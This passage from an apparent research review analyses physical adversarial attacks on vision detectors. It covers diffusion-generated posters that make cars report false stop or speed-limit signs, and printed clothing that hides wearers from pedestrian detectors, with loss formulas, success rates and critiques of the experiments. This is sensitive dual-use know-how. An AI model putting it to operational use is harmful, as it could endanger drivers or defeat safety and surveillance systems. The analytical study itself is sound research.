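Simulating the viewing angle introduces another source of error. Yuan and Zhang compared photographs of their printed patches with flat distortions of the kind used in AngleRoCL. At distances under 1 m and angles of 45 degrees or more, the distortions predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was 0.2%. At 1 to 3 m and the same angles, they predicted 56%, and the real rate was 67%. Those patches were optimised against a classifier, so the size of the error may differ for generated stop signs. But because the error went in both directions, a digital angle-aware success rate can't be used as an upper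 or lower limit on a print's success rate.

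## Generated traffic signs tested across distance, angle and light

Ji and colleagues photographed their printed patches from many angles but at only one distance. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign, an attack they published in November 2025, under a wider range of road conditions. They printed posters meant to make a detector report a traffic sign, then filmed them from several angles at distances of up to 30 m, in sun, under cloud and at night. They also drove two production cars past the posters.

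DiffSign combines a prompt with optimisation, so the attacker needs the weights of a surrogate detector, in this case YOLOv5. The two main targets are a stop sign and the Chinese sign for a 5 km/h speed limit. A car responding to such a low limit might brake sharply and be hit by the vehicle behind.

### Three problems with generated signs

The first problem is that detections can appear in the wrong place. An optimiser that rewards any detection of the target sign may produce many small detections in the background while the main object goes undetected. In one of the team's examples, the detector identified a robot's leg joints as speed-limit signs. Details that small would disappear if the camera were further from the poster.

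The second is text that gives the sign away. Drawing the word STOP very reliably raises a stop-sign score, but it also lets people recognise the sign. MAGIC and AngleRoCL could raise scores the same way.

The third is that the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, draws some signs well, such as stop signs, but others poorly, such as Chinese speed-limit signs. An optimiser can only search among pictures the generator can draw.

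Cropping and a box filter address the first problem. In each round, the generator produces a picture and the program runs the YOLOv5 detector on it. If the detector finds the target sign, the program crops the picture to that area; otherwise it keeps the whole picture. Cropping focuses the search on the main object, because that is usually where the detector finds the sign in the early rounds. The program then transforms the picture to simulate different views, pastes it at a random position in a photograph of a real scene, and runs the detector again. The filter keeps only the few detection boxes that overlap most with the pasted picture.

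### The two losses

A loss is a number that the optimiser tries to make small. DiffSign's detection loss measures how far the remaining boxes fall short of the confidence the attacker wants:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(\max(\tau - s_c,\; 0)\big)^2$$

Here $C$ is the set of boxes that pass the filter, $s_c$ is the detector's confidence that box $c$ contains the target sign, and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. As in AngleRoCL's training, raising a box's confidence above $\tau$ has no further effect.

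The similarity loss addresses the telltale text. The program takes the prompt and deletes the words that describe the genuine sign, which leaves only the feature the attacker wants instead, such as a painted ghost. Ma and colleagues call the remainder the masked prompt. CLIP then scores how well the picture matches it:

$$L_s = 1 - \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(X),\; E_{\text{text}}(m)\big)$$

In this formula, $X$ is the picture, $m$ is the masked prompt, and the two $E$s turn them into lists of numbers that can be compared. The loss is small when the picture clearly shows the ghost. The optimiser minimises the sum

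$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the detector's score counts.

Nothing in $L_s$ forbids the word STOP. It only rewards pictures that resemble the ghost more, which tends to push the lettering out.

To reduce the total, the program adjusts the generator's starting noise and the embedding of the blank prompt, the $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula. It doesn't change the attacker's prompt or the generator's weights. Tracing each adjustment through every denoising step would take a lot of computing, so the program uses a rough approximation.

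DiffSign takes 27 minutes to generate one attack on a single Nvidia A100. Ma and colleagues also timed their own versions of two methods that optimise pixels. Zhao and colleagues' method took 47 minutes, and the method from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had also produced a false 5 km/h sign, took 63. Ma and colleagues attribute DiffSign's shorter time to generated images being inherently robust in the physical world, although its simulated views and backgrounds are themselves a form of expectation over transformation.

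### Style control as a tool of attack

For signs that the generator hardly knows, DiffSign starts from an existing picture instead of random noise, using inversion to find the matching latent.

The attacker can control the style of the adversarial image in two ways. The attacker can supply a reference image, whose look the adversarial image takes on. Alternatively, the attacker can start with a genuine sign, such as a standard 5 km/h sign, and replace the part of the prompt that describes the number with something else, such as a robot. The generator then redraws the sign to match.

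Controlling style by prompt therefore leaves much of the real sign's appearance for the detector to use. The result is adversarial because the number is missing, so a driver has no speed limit to read. This is a milder disagreement between people and detectors than one over a stop sign with all four recognition cues altered.

### Sun, cloud and night

For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 cm square, the size Zhao and colleagues had used. They used a camera with the same focal length and resolution as the cameras in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system used in industry. They filmed the posters from far to near and measured the share of video frames in which YOLOv5 detected the target sign.

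| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Across all conditions, the attack worked in 83.3% of frames. Its success rates were much lower for the stop sign, averaging 69.3%, than for the speed-limit sign, averaging 97.7%.

These are still high rates for a printed image over such a range. But a success rate over frames can look more precise than it is, because neighbouring frames from one approach to the sign are nearly identical. Filming a few posters for a long time gives many frames but little information about how another poster would do.

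The different detectors may explain part of the gap between the signs. For stop signs, the researchers used the standard YOLOv5, trained on COCO's everyday objects. For speed limits, they retrained it on the 50 most common kinds of traffic sign in TT100K, a collection of Chinese street pictures. A detector trained only on traffic signs may be more likely to label a round object on a pole as one. The posters also differed, since the speed-limit ones presumably used style control, without which the attack rarely worked in digital tests.

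Ma and colleagues suggest that the stop signs did worse at night because visibility was low, and they cite *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* for the same effect, but that paper's results were mixed. Its team also filmed a false 5 km/h sign in sun, cloud and darkness, and the sign worked best at night, particularly between 10 and 20 m. Within 10 m at night it mostly failed, which the team attributed to reflections. In daylight it did well between 10 and 15 m and almost failed at 25 m.

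Darkness alone also can't explain DiffSign's results, because the speed-limit posters worked almost as well at night as by day. The stop-sign detector might miss more signs of any kind in poor light. Filming a real stop sign on the same evening would have tested this. The night test was also fairly bright, since most street lighting gives well under 80 lux.

Sunlight can help or hurt an attack, depending on distance. In sun, Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign worked very well from 5 to 15 m, where the camera recorded the print more clearly, but its success rate dropped quickly beyond 15 m, which they put down to reflections. On a cloudy day, it still worked in more than 80% of frames out to 25 m when the camera faced it directly. DiffSign's stop sign worked better in sun than under cloud over the full 30 m.

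*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that raising the false speed-limit sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m increased the attack's success rate within 10 m from 60% to 100%, but reduced it by 25% between 15 and 20 m. Ma and colleagues report results for distance, angle and light, but not height.

### Transfer by detector and distance

Most attackers won't know which detector a car uses, so Ma and colleagues ran the stop-sign videos through six other detectors, using footage from a sunny day with the camera facing the poster. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector reported a stop sign.

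| Distance | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLO11 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 99% | 93% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 82% | 44% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 85% | 32% | 41% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
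| 25–30 m | 81% | 98% | 17% | 62% | 100% | 91% | 97% |
| Average | 92% | 94% | 64% | 81% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Within 10 m, the posters fooled every detector almost all the time. Beyond 15 m, the results varied widely by detector. The success rate against YOLOv4 fell steadily to 17%, while Faster R-CNN detected a stop sign at every distance. Four of the six other detectors were fooled more often than YOLOv5, the surrogate model, so the attack had not overfitted to it.

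Ma and colleagues suspect that YOLOv4 is poor at detecting small objects, which is plausible because its rate fell so steadily. If so, it would also miss genuine stop signs at that range. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 m in about one second, so it would have little time to react to a false sign detected only within that distance.

The rates don't always fall with distance. YOLO11 did worse at 20 to 25 m than further away, and YOLOv5 did worst at 10 to 15 m. Lu, Sibai and colleagues observed in 2017 that a printed pattern can work best at one distance. The test used few posters, so these irregularities don't average out.

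The researchers also ran the speed-limit videos through a Faster R-CNN that they retrained on TT100K. It detected the sign in all frames from 5 to 15 m, 70% at 25 to 30 m and 53% within 5 m. The average was 84%. Detection may have been lower within 5 m because few training signs looked that large, or because the details of the altered picture became clear.

DiffSign's rates are much higher than those of the pixel attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, though the two teams used different cameras and detector versions. The pixel attack's false speed-limit sign fooled Faster R-CNN in 54.7% of frames over the same 30 m, and two other detectors in less than 20%. Against its surrogate, also a YOLOv5 trained on TT100K, the attack worked in 60.5% of 630 frames filmed from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h.

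### How much the optimiser adds to the prompt

Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign's images with stop-sign images generated from the same prompts without optimisation, as in the method of Sato and colleagues, so their test can show what optimisation contributes. They sorted the unoptimised images by whether the word STOP appeared in them. The test also included Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign. Software resized and rotated the pictures and pasted them into photographs without stop signs, in 1,000 different combinations.

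| Detector | Prompt alone, no "STOP" | Prompt alone, with "STOP" | Zhao and colleagues | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.8% | 31.0% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 1.6% | 28.2% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.3% | 39.9% | 0.5% | 82.2% |
| YOLO11 | 11.9% | 44.4% | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.5% | 71.7% | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 44.4% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 11.9% | 45.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
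| SSD | 6.0% | 28.1% | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Average | 15.3% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 82.7% |

Optimisation raised the average from 15.3% to 82.7%. Zhao and colleagues' sign worked on YOLOv3, the detector they made it for, but on hardly any others. They had reported better transfer, ranging from 8% to 56% of outdoor frames across other detectors.

The 15.3% rate is far below the 68% to 88% that Sato and colleagues found for signs with altered text. They gave the detectors whole image files, whereas the pictures in this test were at most 150 pixels wide and surrounded by other things. MAGIC's re-test of the altered-text pictures in street scenes gave 40% to 50%, so the prompts that Ma and colleagues chose may also have been weak for this method.

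The comparison also favours DiffSign because its optimiser had 27 minutes to improve each image against YOLOv5. In that time, the same graphics card could generate hundreds of images from the prompt alone. An attacker would keep the best of them, as Sato and colleagues did before they showed prints to the Tesla. It is unknown how much of DiffSign's advantage would remain if the prompt-only images were selected this way.

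DiffSign had an unusual result against DETR, fooling it in 42% of the digital tests but in 99% of the frames of the printed poster. In the digital tests, it fooled DETR slightly less often than plain generated signs with the word STOP. Ji and colleagues' patches also did better in print than on screen. Digital averages are usually more dependable than single results like the one for DETR. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, flat pasting agreed with photographs of the real patches to 93.5% overall, but was badly wrong for close views from the side.

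### What each kind of control buys

Ma and colleagues removed or changed one part of DiffSign at a time and repeated the digital test.

| Version | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the detection loss | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Without the box filter | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| Without the similarity loss | 88.6% | 81.7% |
| Without style control | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| Style from a reference image | 66.9% | 65.7% |
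| Style from a prompt | 85.8% | 82.5% |

The attack depends on the detection loss. Without it, the success rate for stop signs fell to 0.9%, lower than the 8.3% for images made by prompt alone and tested on the same detector. The similarity loss probably explains the difference, since it makes the picture look more like the ghost and less like the sign when there is no detection loss to counter it.

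The box filter matters nearly as much. Without it, optimisation spreads across the background, and fewer than a quarter of attempts succeed.

Removing the similarity loss raised the stop-sign rate from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the word STOP often returned to the picture. Judged by success rate alone, this version would look like the better attack, although people would also see many of its images as stop signs. One defence that Ma and colleagues tried caught the attacks without lettering but missed those with it, so text can affect defences as well as human observers.

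Style control did little to help when the generator could already produce the sign. A prompt raised the stop-sign rate by less than four percentage points, and a reference image lowered it by 15 points. For the speed-limit sign, a prompt raised the rate from 14.6% to 82.5%. The optimiser used the same detector and losses in both cases, so without the prompt it had lacked a suitable starting point.

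Ma and colleagues describe this as supplying knowledge that the generator lacks. More simply, the program started from a picture the detector already recognised and only had to keep it recognisable while removing the number. To test how much the optimiser adds, one could manually cover the number on the genuine sign with a drawing of a robot and show the result to the detector. If the detector recognised this sign almost as often as the generated ones, the generator would mainly be making the picture look better.

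The reference image gives more general control. An attacker can use it to impose their own look and still fool the surrogate about 66% of the time for both signs.

### What people saw

Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign of the target type and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | Saw the target sign | Likely in daily life |
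|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | – |
| Prompt alone, no "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Prompt alone, with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | – | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

The 90% for genuine signs is a firmer baseline than the 65% in the survey by Sato and colleagues, so careless answers were probably less of a problem here. Most people did not see DiffSign's pictures as the target sign (the figure was 21%), but Zhao and colleagues' noisy pixel pattern did equally well on that question. The generator's advantage is that its pictures look like something one might come across, such as street art with a panda in it.

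Even so, 59% of participants did not think DiffSign's images were likely to appear in daily life. They looked at the images one at a time with the question in front of them, whereas a driver passing a poster might not notice it. The study gives one figure for each method, and most of the methods compared imitate stop signs, so it doesn't establish how people would see the speed-limit posters. A separate figure for those posters would be the most useful, because style control starts from a genuine speed-limit sign and the posters had the highest success rates outdoors.

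In a separate test, the researchers made three stop-sign attacks for each recognition cue. They checked by eye that the cue was gone and the others remained, which Sato and colleagues had not done. Another 100 people then judged the pictures.

| Cue removed | Detector reports a stop sign | People see a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
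| All four | 54% | 16% |

Of the four cues, text again mattered most to people and least to the detector. With all four removed, the detector still reported a stop sign in over half of the tests, compared with an average of 22% for Sato and colleagues' whole image files. Three pictures per row are too few to rank the cues reliably, but the gap between people and the detector appears in every row.

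### Two production cars

Earlier attacks have mostly failed against real cars. Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four commercial car models, using two surrogate detectors and two kinds of sign. Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, although the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports making a new car miss or misread a speed-limit sign, but does not report making it detect a sign that wasn't there.

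Ma and colleagues tested two unnamed cars from leading brands. One can't recognise stop signs, so they tested it with the false 5 km/h sign and the other car with a false "Children Crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either directly in front or off to the side. A person in the back seat watched the displays to see whether the sign appeared.

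It did so in 97% of the runs. With ten runs in each of three or four scenarios, that means one failure. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory of signs so that a detection in one run could not carry over to the next.

This is the best result so far for a generated image against a commercial system, ahead of Sato and colleagues, who fooled a Tesla with 8 of 11 prints. But repeated drives past one poster on one afternoon mostly show that the outcome is repeatable. They are weaker evidence about other posters, weather or cars, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much cars differ. Part of the gap between this result and their 6.67% also comes from the type of attack, since sign memory makes it easier to fake a sign but harder to hide one.

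The test also covered only the dashboard display, and the researchers did not report whether either car slowed down. A false speed limit on the display may mislead a driver, and it could have a greater effect in a car that adjusts its own speed.

### A simulated car that has to stop

A car's response to a false sign depends on more than its detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argued that researchers should judge attacks by their effect on the whole vehicle, including the software that tracks objects over time, plans a route and controls the brakes. That paper dealt with attacks that hide objects, and Ma and colleagues applied the idea to false stop signs using PASS, a platform for testing the security of self-driving software in the CARLA driving simulator.

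The simulated car approached a false sign ten times, each time from a different random position. It stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign, but never with the two kinds of image made by prompt alone or with Zhao and colleagues' sign.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. The car's detector recognised DiffSign's signs from much further away than the others, which it picked up only at close range, too late to affect the car's decisions. A test of printed posters supports this explanation. YOLOv3 recognised DiffSign's poster from as far as 30 m, but Zhao and colleagues' poster from only about 15 m, even though it had been made for that detector. Zhao and colleagues had measured a longer range on a cloudy day, so the light may have contributed to the difference.

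The result of 100% against 0% overstates the difference between the methods, because the car either stops or doesn't, and a modest difference in detection range can decide every run. In the digital tests, generated images with the word STOP fooled YOLOv5 40% of the time, and 68% of people took them for stop signs. Yet the simulated car did not stop for the one it encountered in any of the ten runs, which used different starting positions but the same image. Testing a genuine stop sign in the same scene, and several images from each method, would have shown how early the car must detect a sign to stop for it.

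## Printed clothing that hides people from detectors

Ma and colleagues' posters only had to make a detector report a sign. A print that hides its wearer must keep the detector's "person" score low in every box, even though it usually leaves the face and legs uncovered. The main designs so far use a diffusion model to make the print look like something people might wear, and an optimiser with access to a detector to make it hide the wearer.

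### BadPatch: starting from a chosen picture

*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024), first called DiffPatch, lets the attacker choose the picture. A later version appeared at an ICCV 2025 workshop. Captioning software describes the picture, and the caption serves as the prompt, but this text has little effect.

The program first inverts the picture by running Stable Diffusion's denoising process backwards. On the way forward again, guidance magnifies small errors at every step, so the redrawn picture drifts away from the original. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the embedding of the blank prompt separately at each step $t$:

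$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \big\| z^{*}_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(z_t, \varnothing_t, C) \big\|^2$$

Here $z^{*}_{t-1}$ is the latent recorded during inversion, $z_{t-1}$ is the latent that guided denoising produces from the current latent $z_t$, $\varnothing_t$ is the blank prompt's embedding and $C$ is the encoded caption. Once the denoising path matches the inversion path, the generator reproduces the picture almost perfectly.

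The optimiser then pastes the print made from the latent onto people in photographs, runs a detector and changes the latent to lower the scores of all boxes that overlap a real person. An earlier method lowered only the highest score in each photograph, which could belong to someone without a print.

BadPatch inverts the original picture only halfway, to a latent that still holds much of the design, and limits how far the optimiser can move that latent. If the optimiser started from nearly pure noise, a small change could grow into a different picture over the many denoising steps. In the paper's tests, starting halfway gave a high success rate and kept the print closer to a description of the original.

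A mask allows shapes other than squares, such as the outline of an animal. The program replaces everything outside the outline with a plain colour and blocks changes there. Without the mask, details of the main figure became distorted.

In the main test, the researchers digitally pasted patches onto people in INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and counted successes at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the average result for the ten patches made for other detectors.

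| Detector | Plain grey patch | Unaltered picture | BadPatch, made for this detector | BadPatch, made for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 16.5% | 29.7% | 70.4% | 43.0% |
| YOLOv5s | 15.5% | 35.0% | 69.9% | 48.0% |
| YOLOv10s | 13.2% | 16.0% | 66.1% | 31.4% |
| YOLOv12s | 12.3% | 17.4% | 63.7% | 25.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.3% | 23.3% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| DETR | 34.4% | 33.6% | 46.5% | 38.5% |
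| RT-DETR | 16.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 45.4% |

A grey patch counts as a success 12% to 34% of the time, partly because it covers some of the person. Even before optimisation, the picture does better than grey on most detectors, and it reaches half of the final 69.9% success rate on YOLOv5s. The attack transfers weakly to YOLOv12s, the newest detector tested, where the optimised picture improves on the unaltered one by less than eight percentage points.

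### Average precision and success rate

Many papers on hiding attacks report average precision instead of a success rate. To calculate it, software sorts all the boxes labelled "person" by confidence and goes down the list. A box is correct if it overlaps a real person's box sufficiently, usually by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real people found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

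$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

A lower average precision is counted as a stronger attack, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people are better hidden. If a patch lowers everyone's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the attack's success rate at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 0% to 100%. Yet average precision stays the same if no false box scores above 0.4, because it depends only on how the boxes rank by score. But a patch that produces many confident false boxes lowers average precision even if the detector still finds everyone.

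*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared clothing patterns on YOLOv5 in a digital test. Two older patterns, AdvReal and AdvCaT, hid the wearer about equally often (72.5% and 73.6%). But only 24.3% of the detector's "person" boxes were correct with AdvReal, compared with 93.3% with AdvCaT. Someone watching the camera feed would see false boxes around a person wearing AdvReal, which could draw attention to the wearer.

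Attacks can also rank differently on the two measures. In one of Wang, Ma and Jiang's tests, NAP, a patch generated by a GAN, had a success rate of 78.9%, compared with 56.8% for T-SEA, a garish pixel pattern. But T-SEA reduced average precision slightly more, to 12.2%, compared with 13.7% for NAP.

### The T-shirt photographs

For a physical test, Wang, Ma and Jiang printed nine designs on T-shirts and photographed 20 volunteers in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, an underground station and a shopping centre. Their dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, has 1,131 photographs of individuals and groups, some with more than ten people. Boxes mark the people and patches in each photograph, so the dataset is also useful for training defences.

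The photographs include the folds, poses and crowds that digital tests leave out. But the main paper gives results for only one detector, YOLOv5s, in a graph across confidence thresholds. It doesn't separate the results by pose, folds, distance or place, and it mentions no matching photographs of the same people in ordinary shirts. So the dataset shows that the shirts can work in varied places, but not which conditions make them fail. The researchers also refined the method several times during the six months of collecting and labelling, so some designs may work better than others for reasons unrelated to the scene.

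Much of the missing analysis is possible with the existing labels. The height of a person's bounding box roughly indicates their distance, and anyone could run newer detectors on the same photographs. Isolating the effect of folds would require more labels, and a fair baseline would require new photographs.

### Matching a shirt to a described place

Text matters more in PG-ECAP, which Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*. The prompt describes a pattern that suits the wearer's surroundings, such as leafy greens for a wood, and the attacker changes the prompt when the surroundings change. The optimiser adjusts the generator's starting noise to hide the wearer. Left alone, it gradually turns the green pattern into something else, so two additional losses hold it back:

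$$L = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + \beta L_{\text{prompt}} + \gamma L_{\text{latent}}$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the detector's confidence. $L_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the cross-attention maps, which link each word to regions of the picture, differ from those of the unoptimised picture. $L_{\text{latent}}$ measures the same difference for the finished latent. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance hiding the wearer against keeping the pattern.

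In the physical test, a volunteer wore a long-sleeved shirt covered with a green pattern made against YOLOv5. The team filmed the volunteer in a lobby, a hallway, a wood and on a lawn, from the front, back and side and while waving, with 300 frames for each combination. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 94.14% of frames on average. The rate ranged from 92.75% in the wood to 95.59%, so blending into the scene isn't what hides the wearer from the detector, and may only help with human observers.

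A rate of 94.14% still means YOLOv5 found the person in about 18 frames of each 30-second clip. The team doesn't give the camera's distance and didn't test the shirt on other detectors. A person in ordinary clothes also appeared for comparison, but the paper reports no rate for them.

### Letting the subject change during the search

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that a fixed subject limits the attack, because the pattern that best hides a person may not be a picture of a dog. Their search starts with a prompt for a picture of a dog but adjusts the embedding of "dog", as AngleRoCL does with its learned word. The search alternates between changing this embedding, which can turn the dog into another subject, and changing the starting noise, which alters details of the current subject. The prompt therefore sets only the starting point and the general form of the picture,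 while the optimisation determines the final subject.

The best-known result is an average precision of 4.37% on YOLOv2, compared with 9.70% for PG-ECAP, an earlier attack. Li, Yan and colleagues measured 57.81% for YOLOv2 with a plain grey patch, so both attacks remove most of what the detector would otherwise find, and the difference between them is comparatively small.

It may even be smaller than the variation between laboratories. Yan, Zou and colleagues list an average precision of 22.63% for NAP patches made and tested on YOLOv4 with INRIA photographs, while Li, Yan and colleagues list 64.16% for the same combination.

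A test on YOLOv3 shows what each part contributes:

| What the optimiser may change | Picture size | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 256 pixels | 32.97% |
| Starting noise only | 256 pixels | 56.53% |
| Both | 256 pixels | 22.87% |
| Starting noise only | 512 pixels | 24.24% |

At 256 pixels, allowing the subject to change makes the attack much stronger, but drawing the dog at 512 pixels, a size at which the generator works better, is nearly as effective. The researchers don't report results for the full method at 512 pixels, so it isn't clear how much a changing subject adds when the generator works properly. The choice of subject does matter at that size, since the detector's average precision ranged from 25% to 60% across the other prompts they tried, with a field of sunflowers the worst for the attacker. But an attacker could try several fixed subjects and keep the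 best.

For the physical test, the team attached 40 cm × 40 cm prints to volunteers and photographed them. The paper shows example pictures in which four detectors miss people or give them low scores, but it reports no success rates.

### Cloth bends and people move

A poster is flat, so a single geometric distortion describes how it looks from any angle. Cloth folds differently with each movement, which hides some parts of the pattern and stretches others. A raised arm or a turn of the body can hide half of a chest print.

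Covering the whole garment with an adversarial pattern ensures that some of it always faces the camera. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes printing the pattern repeatedly on cloth and then tailoring the cloth. In the digital test by Wang, Long and colleagues, repeating NAP's patch over the clothing raised its success rate from 37.7% to 66.7%, and repeating T-SEA's patch raised its rate from 41.2% to 94.6%.

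Another approach is to simulate the cloth during optimisation. The usual tool, a thin-plate spline, bends a flat picture smoothly by moving a few points on it. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, argue that this reproduces slight distortions but not the effect of large changes of pose. They built digital models of real people from video, with a map that links each point on the body to a point on the print. They then optimised a diffusion model's starting noise over many sampled poses, camera positions and lights, which extends expectation over transformation to body movement. They report that their printed clothes succeeded 85% of the time when people moved freely, compared with 25% for AdvCaT.

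*UV-Attack* reports a digital success rate of 92.7% on a detector from the R-CNN family. A rival team, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), re-tested the method on Faster R-CNN with people from the same motion-capture collection and reported 43.28% in *VFACamou*. The settings may have differed, but the gap is a reason to treat any single team's success rate with caution.

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how cloth affects these attacks, although its method uses no diffusion model. Zhou, Chan and colleagues optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat over simulated walks, with software that models how fabrics hang and swing. They had the garments made and ran YOLOv3 on 200 video clips of people wearing them. They also made versions with parts of the method removed.

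| Printed version | Frames in which the wearer was hidden | Clips with the wearer hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |

Leaving out the cloth simulation reduced the attack's success the most. The hat also mattered a great deal, which suggests that when only the T-shirt is printed, the wearer's head remains an important cue for the detector. Fabric made little difference in digital tests, where success rates were 90% to 92% for denim, cotton and chiffon.

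The last column is more relevant to surveillance, since a single detection is enough to reveal someone. If the print had an independent 86.2% chance of working in each frame, a clip of only 30 frames would have no detections about 1% of the time. The actual figure is far higher, so failures must cluster in certain clips. The print seems to work throughout some walks and fail repeatedly in others.

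These figures come mostly from cameras looking down at people, which makes hiding easier. In the digital tests, a weak older attack succeeded 7% of the time when the camera looked down at 40 degrees and 53% at 70 degrees. Detectors probably miss many people at such steep angles whatever they wear, and the team doesn't report how often detectors missed people in ordinary clothes.

### Natural appearance against strength

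Requiring a print to look natural rules out some patterns, which may include the one that best hides the wearer from a detector. The best natural-looking pattern therefore cannot outperform the best pattern overall. However, optimisers rarely find the best pattern with or without this restriction, so a natural-looking print can still perform better in a particular comparison.

BadPatch, by Wang, Ma and Jiang, shows a trade-off between fooling the detector and keeping the print close to the original picture. The method can run twice, using the first print as the starting picture for the second run. On YOLOv5s, the second run raised the success rate from 65.6% to 69.9% but lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well the print matches a description of the original picture, from 73.2% to 60.0%. On Faster R-CNN, success rose by about one percentage point, with a similar drop in the CLIP score.

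Natural-looking prints can also do worse than garish ones against detectors they weren't made to fool. T-SEA's garish pattern and one of the BadPatch prints were both made to fool YOLOv4-tiny. Against YOLOv12s, the T-SEA pattern succeeded 62.1% of the time and the BadPatch print 21.0%. Against RT-DETR, the BadPatch print did better, succeeding 46.5% of the time compared with 32.1% for T-SEA.

Yan, Zou and colleagues say that Diff-NAT looks natural and is also a strong attack. They compare it with other natural-looking patches, but Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, used the same photographs to test two patches that look less natural. These were AdvPatch, a plain pixel attack from 2019, and their own TriPatch, which they concede could look more natural. The table gives average precision on the detector each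 patch was made for.

| Detector | AdvPatch (2019) | TriPatch (2026) | Diff-NAT (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66% | 0.89% | 4.37% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89% | 11.98% | 22.87% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 2.15% | 5.63% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67% | 18.87% | 13.71% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 28.40% | 31.99% |

Diff-NAT beats the older pixel attack on four of the five detectors but does worse than TriPatch on four. The two papers report identical figures for some older methods, so their tests are probably similar, though the patches may have differed in size. Natural-looking patches now largely match the pixel attacks of 2019, but the strongest recent results still mostly come from patches with fewer limits on their appearance.

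The evidence that these patches look natural is also weak. When 45 people each picked the four most natural of 16 patches, 34 of them chose Diff-NAT's patch for YOLOv3. Diff-NAT's other five patches got between 12 and 17 votes each, little more than the average of 11. In another study, ten people rated how well shirts matched a green background. They gave PG-ECAP's shirt 5.56 out of 7 and the runner-up 3.00, but only PG-ECAP's pattern was designed to be leafy green. None of these studies tested whether passers-by would notice the wearer.

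Camouflage can make an adversarial pattern less conspicuous, because irregular blotches are normal in it and the optimiser can arrange them freely. Full camouflage dress would still stand out in an office. AdvTiles, which doesn't need a diffusion model, builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles and chooses both their shapes and their arrangement. In the digital test on YOLOv5, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, about the same as the best garish pattern repeated over the whole garment (97.2%).

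### Physical tests from 2026

*VFACamou*, from June 2026, is the closest recent test of a generated print. A prompt guides a diffusion model towards a texture such as bark, and additional losses keep the colours close to military camouflage. Yan, Liu and colleagues printed the result on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, in different poses and at different distances. They ran five detectors on the video, the newest being YOLOv8, from 2023. They judge the attack strong but give the physical success rates only as a graph. In digital tests, training the pattern at several apparent sizes raised its success rate against Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%, so distance was probably a serious problem without this training.

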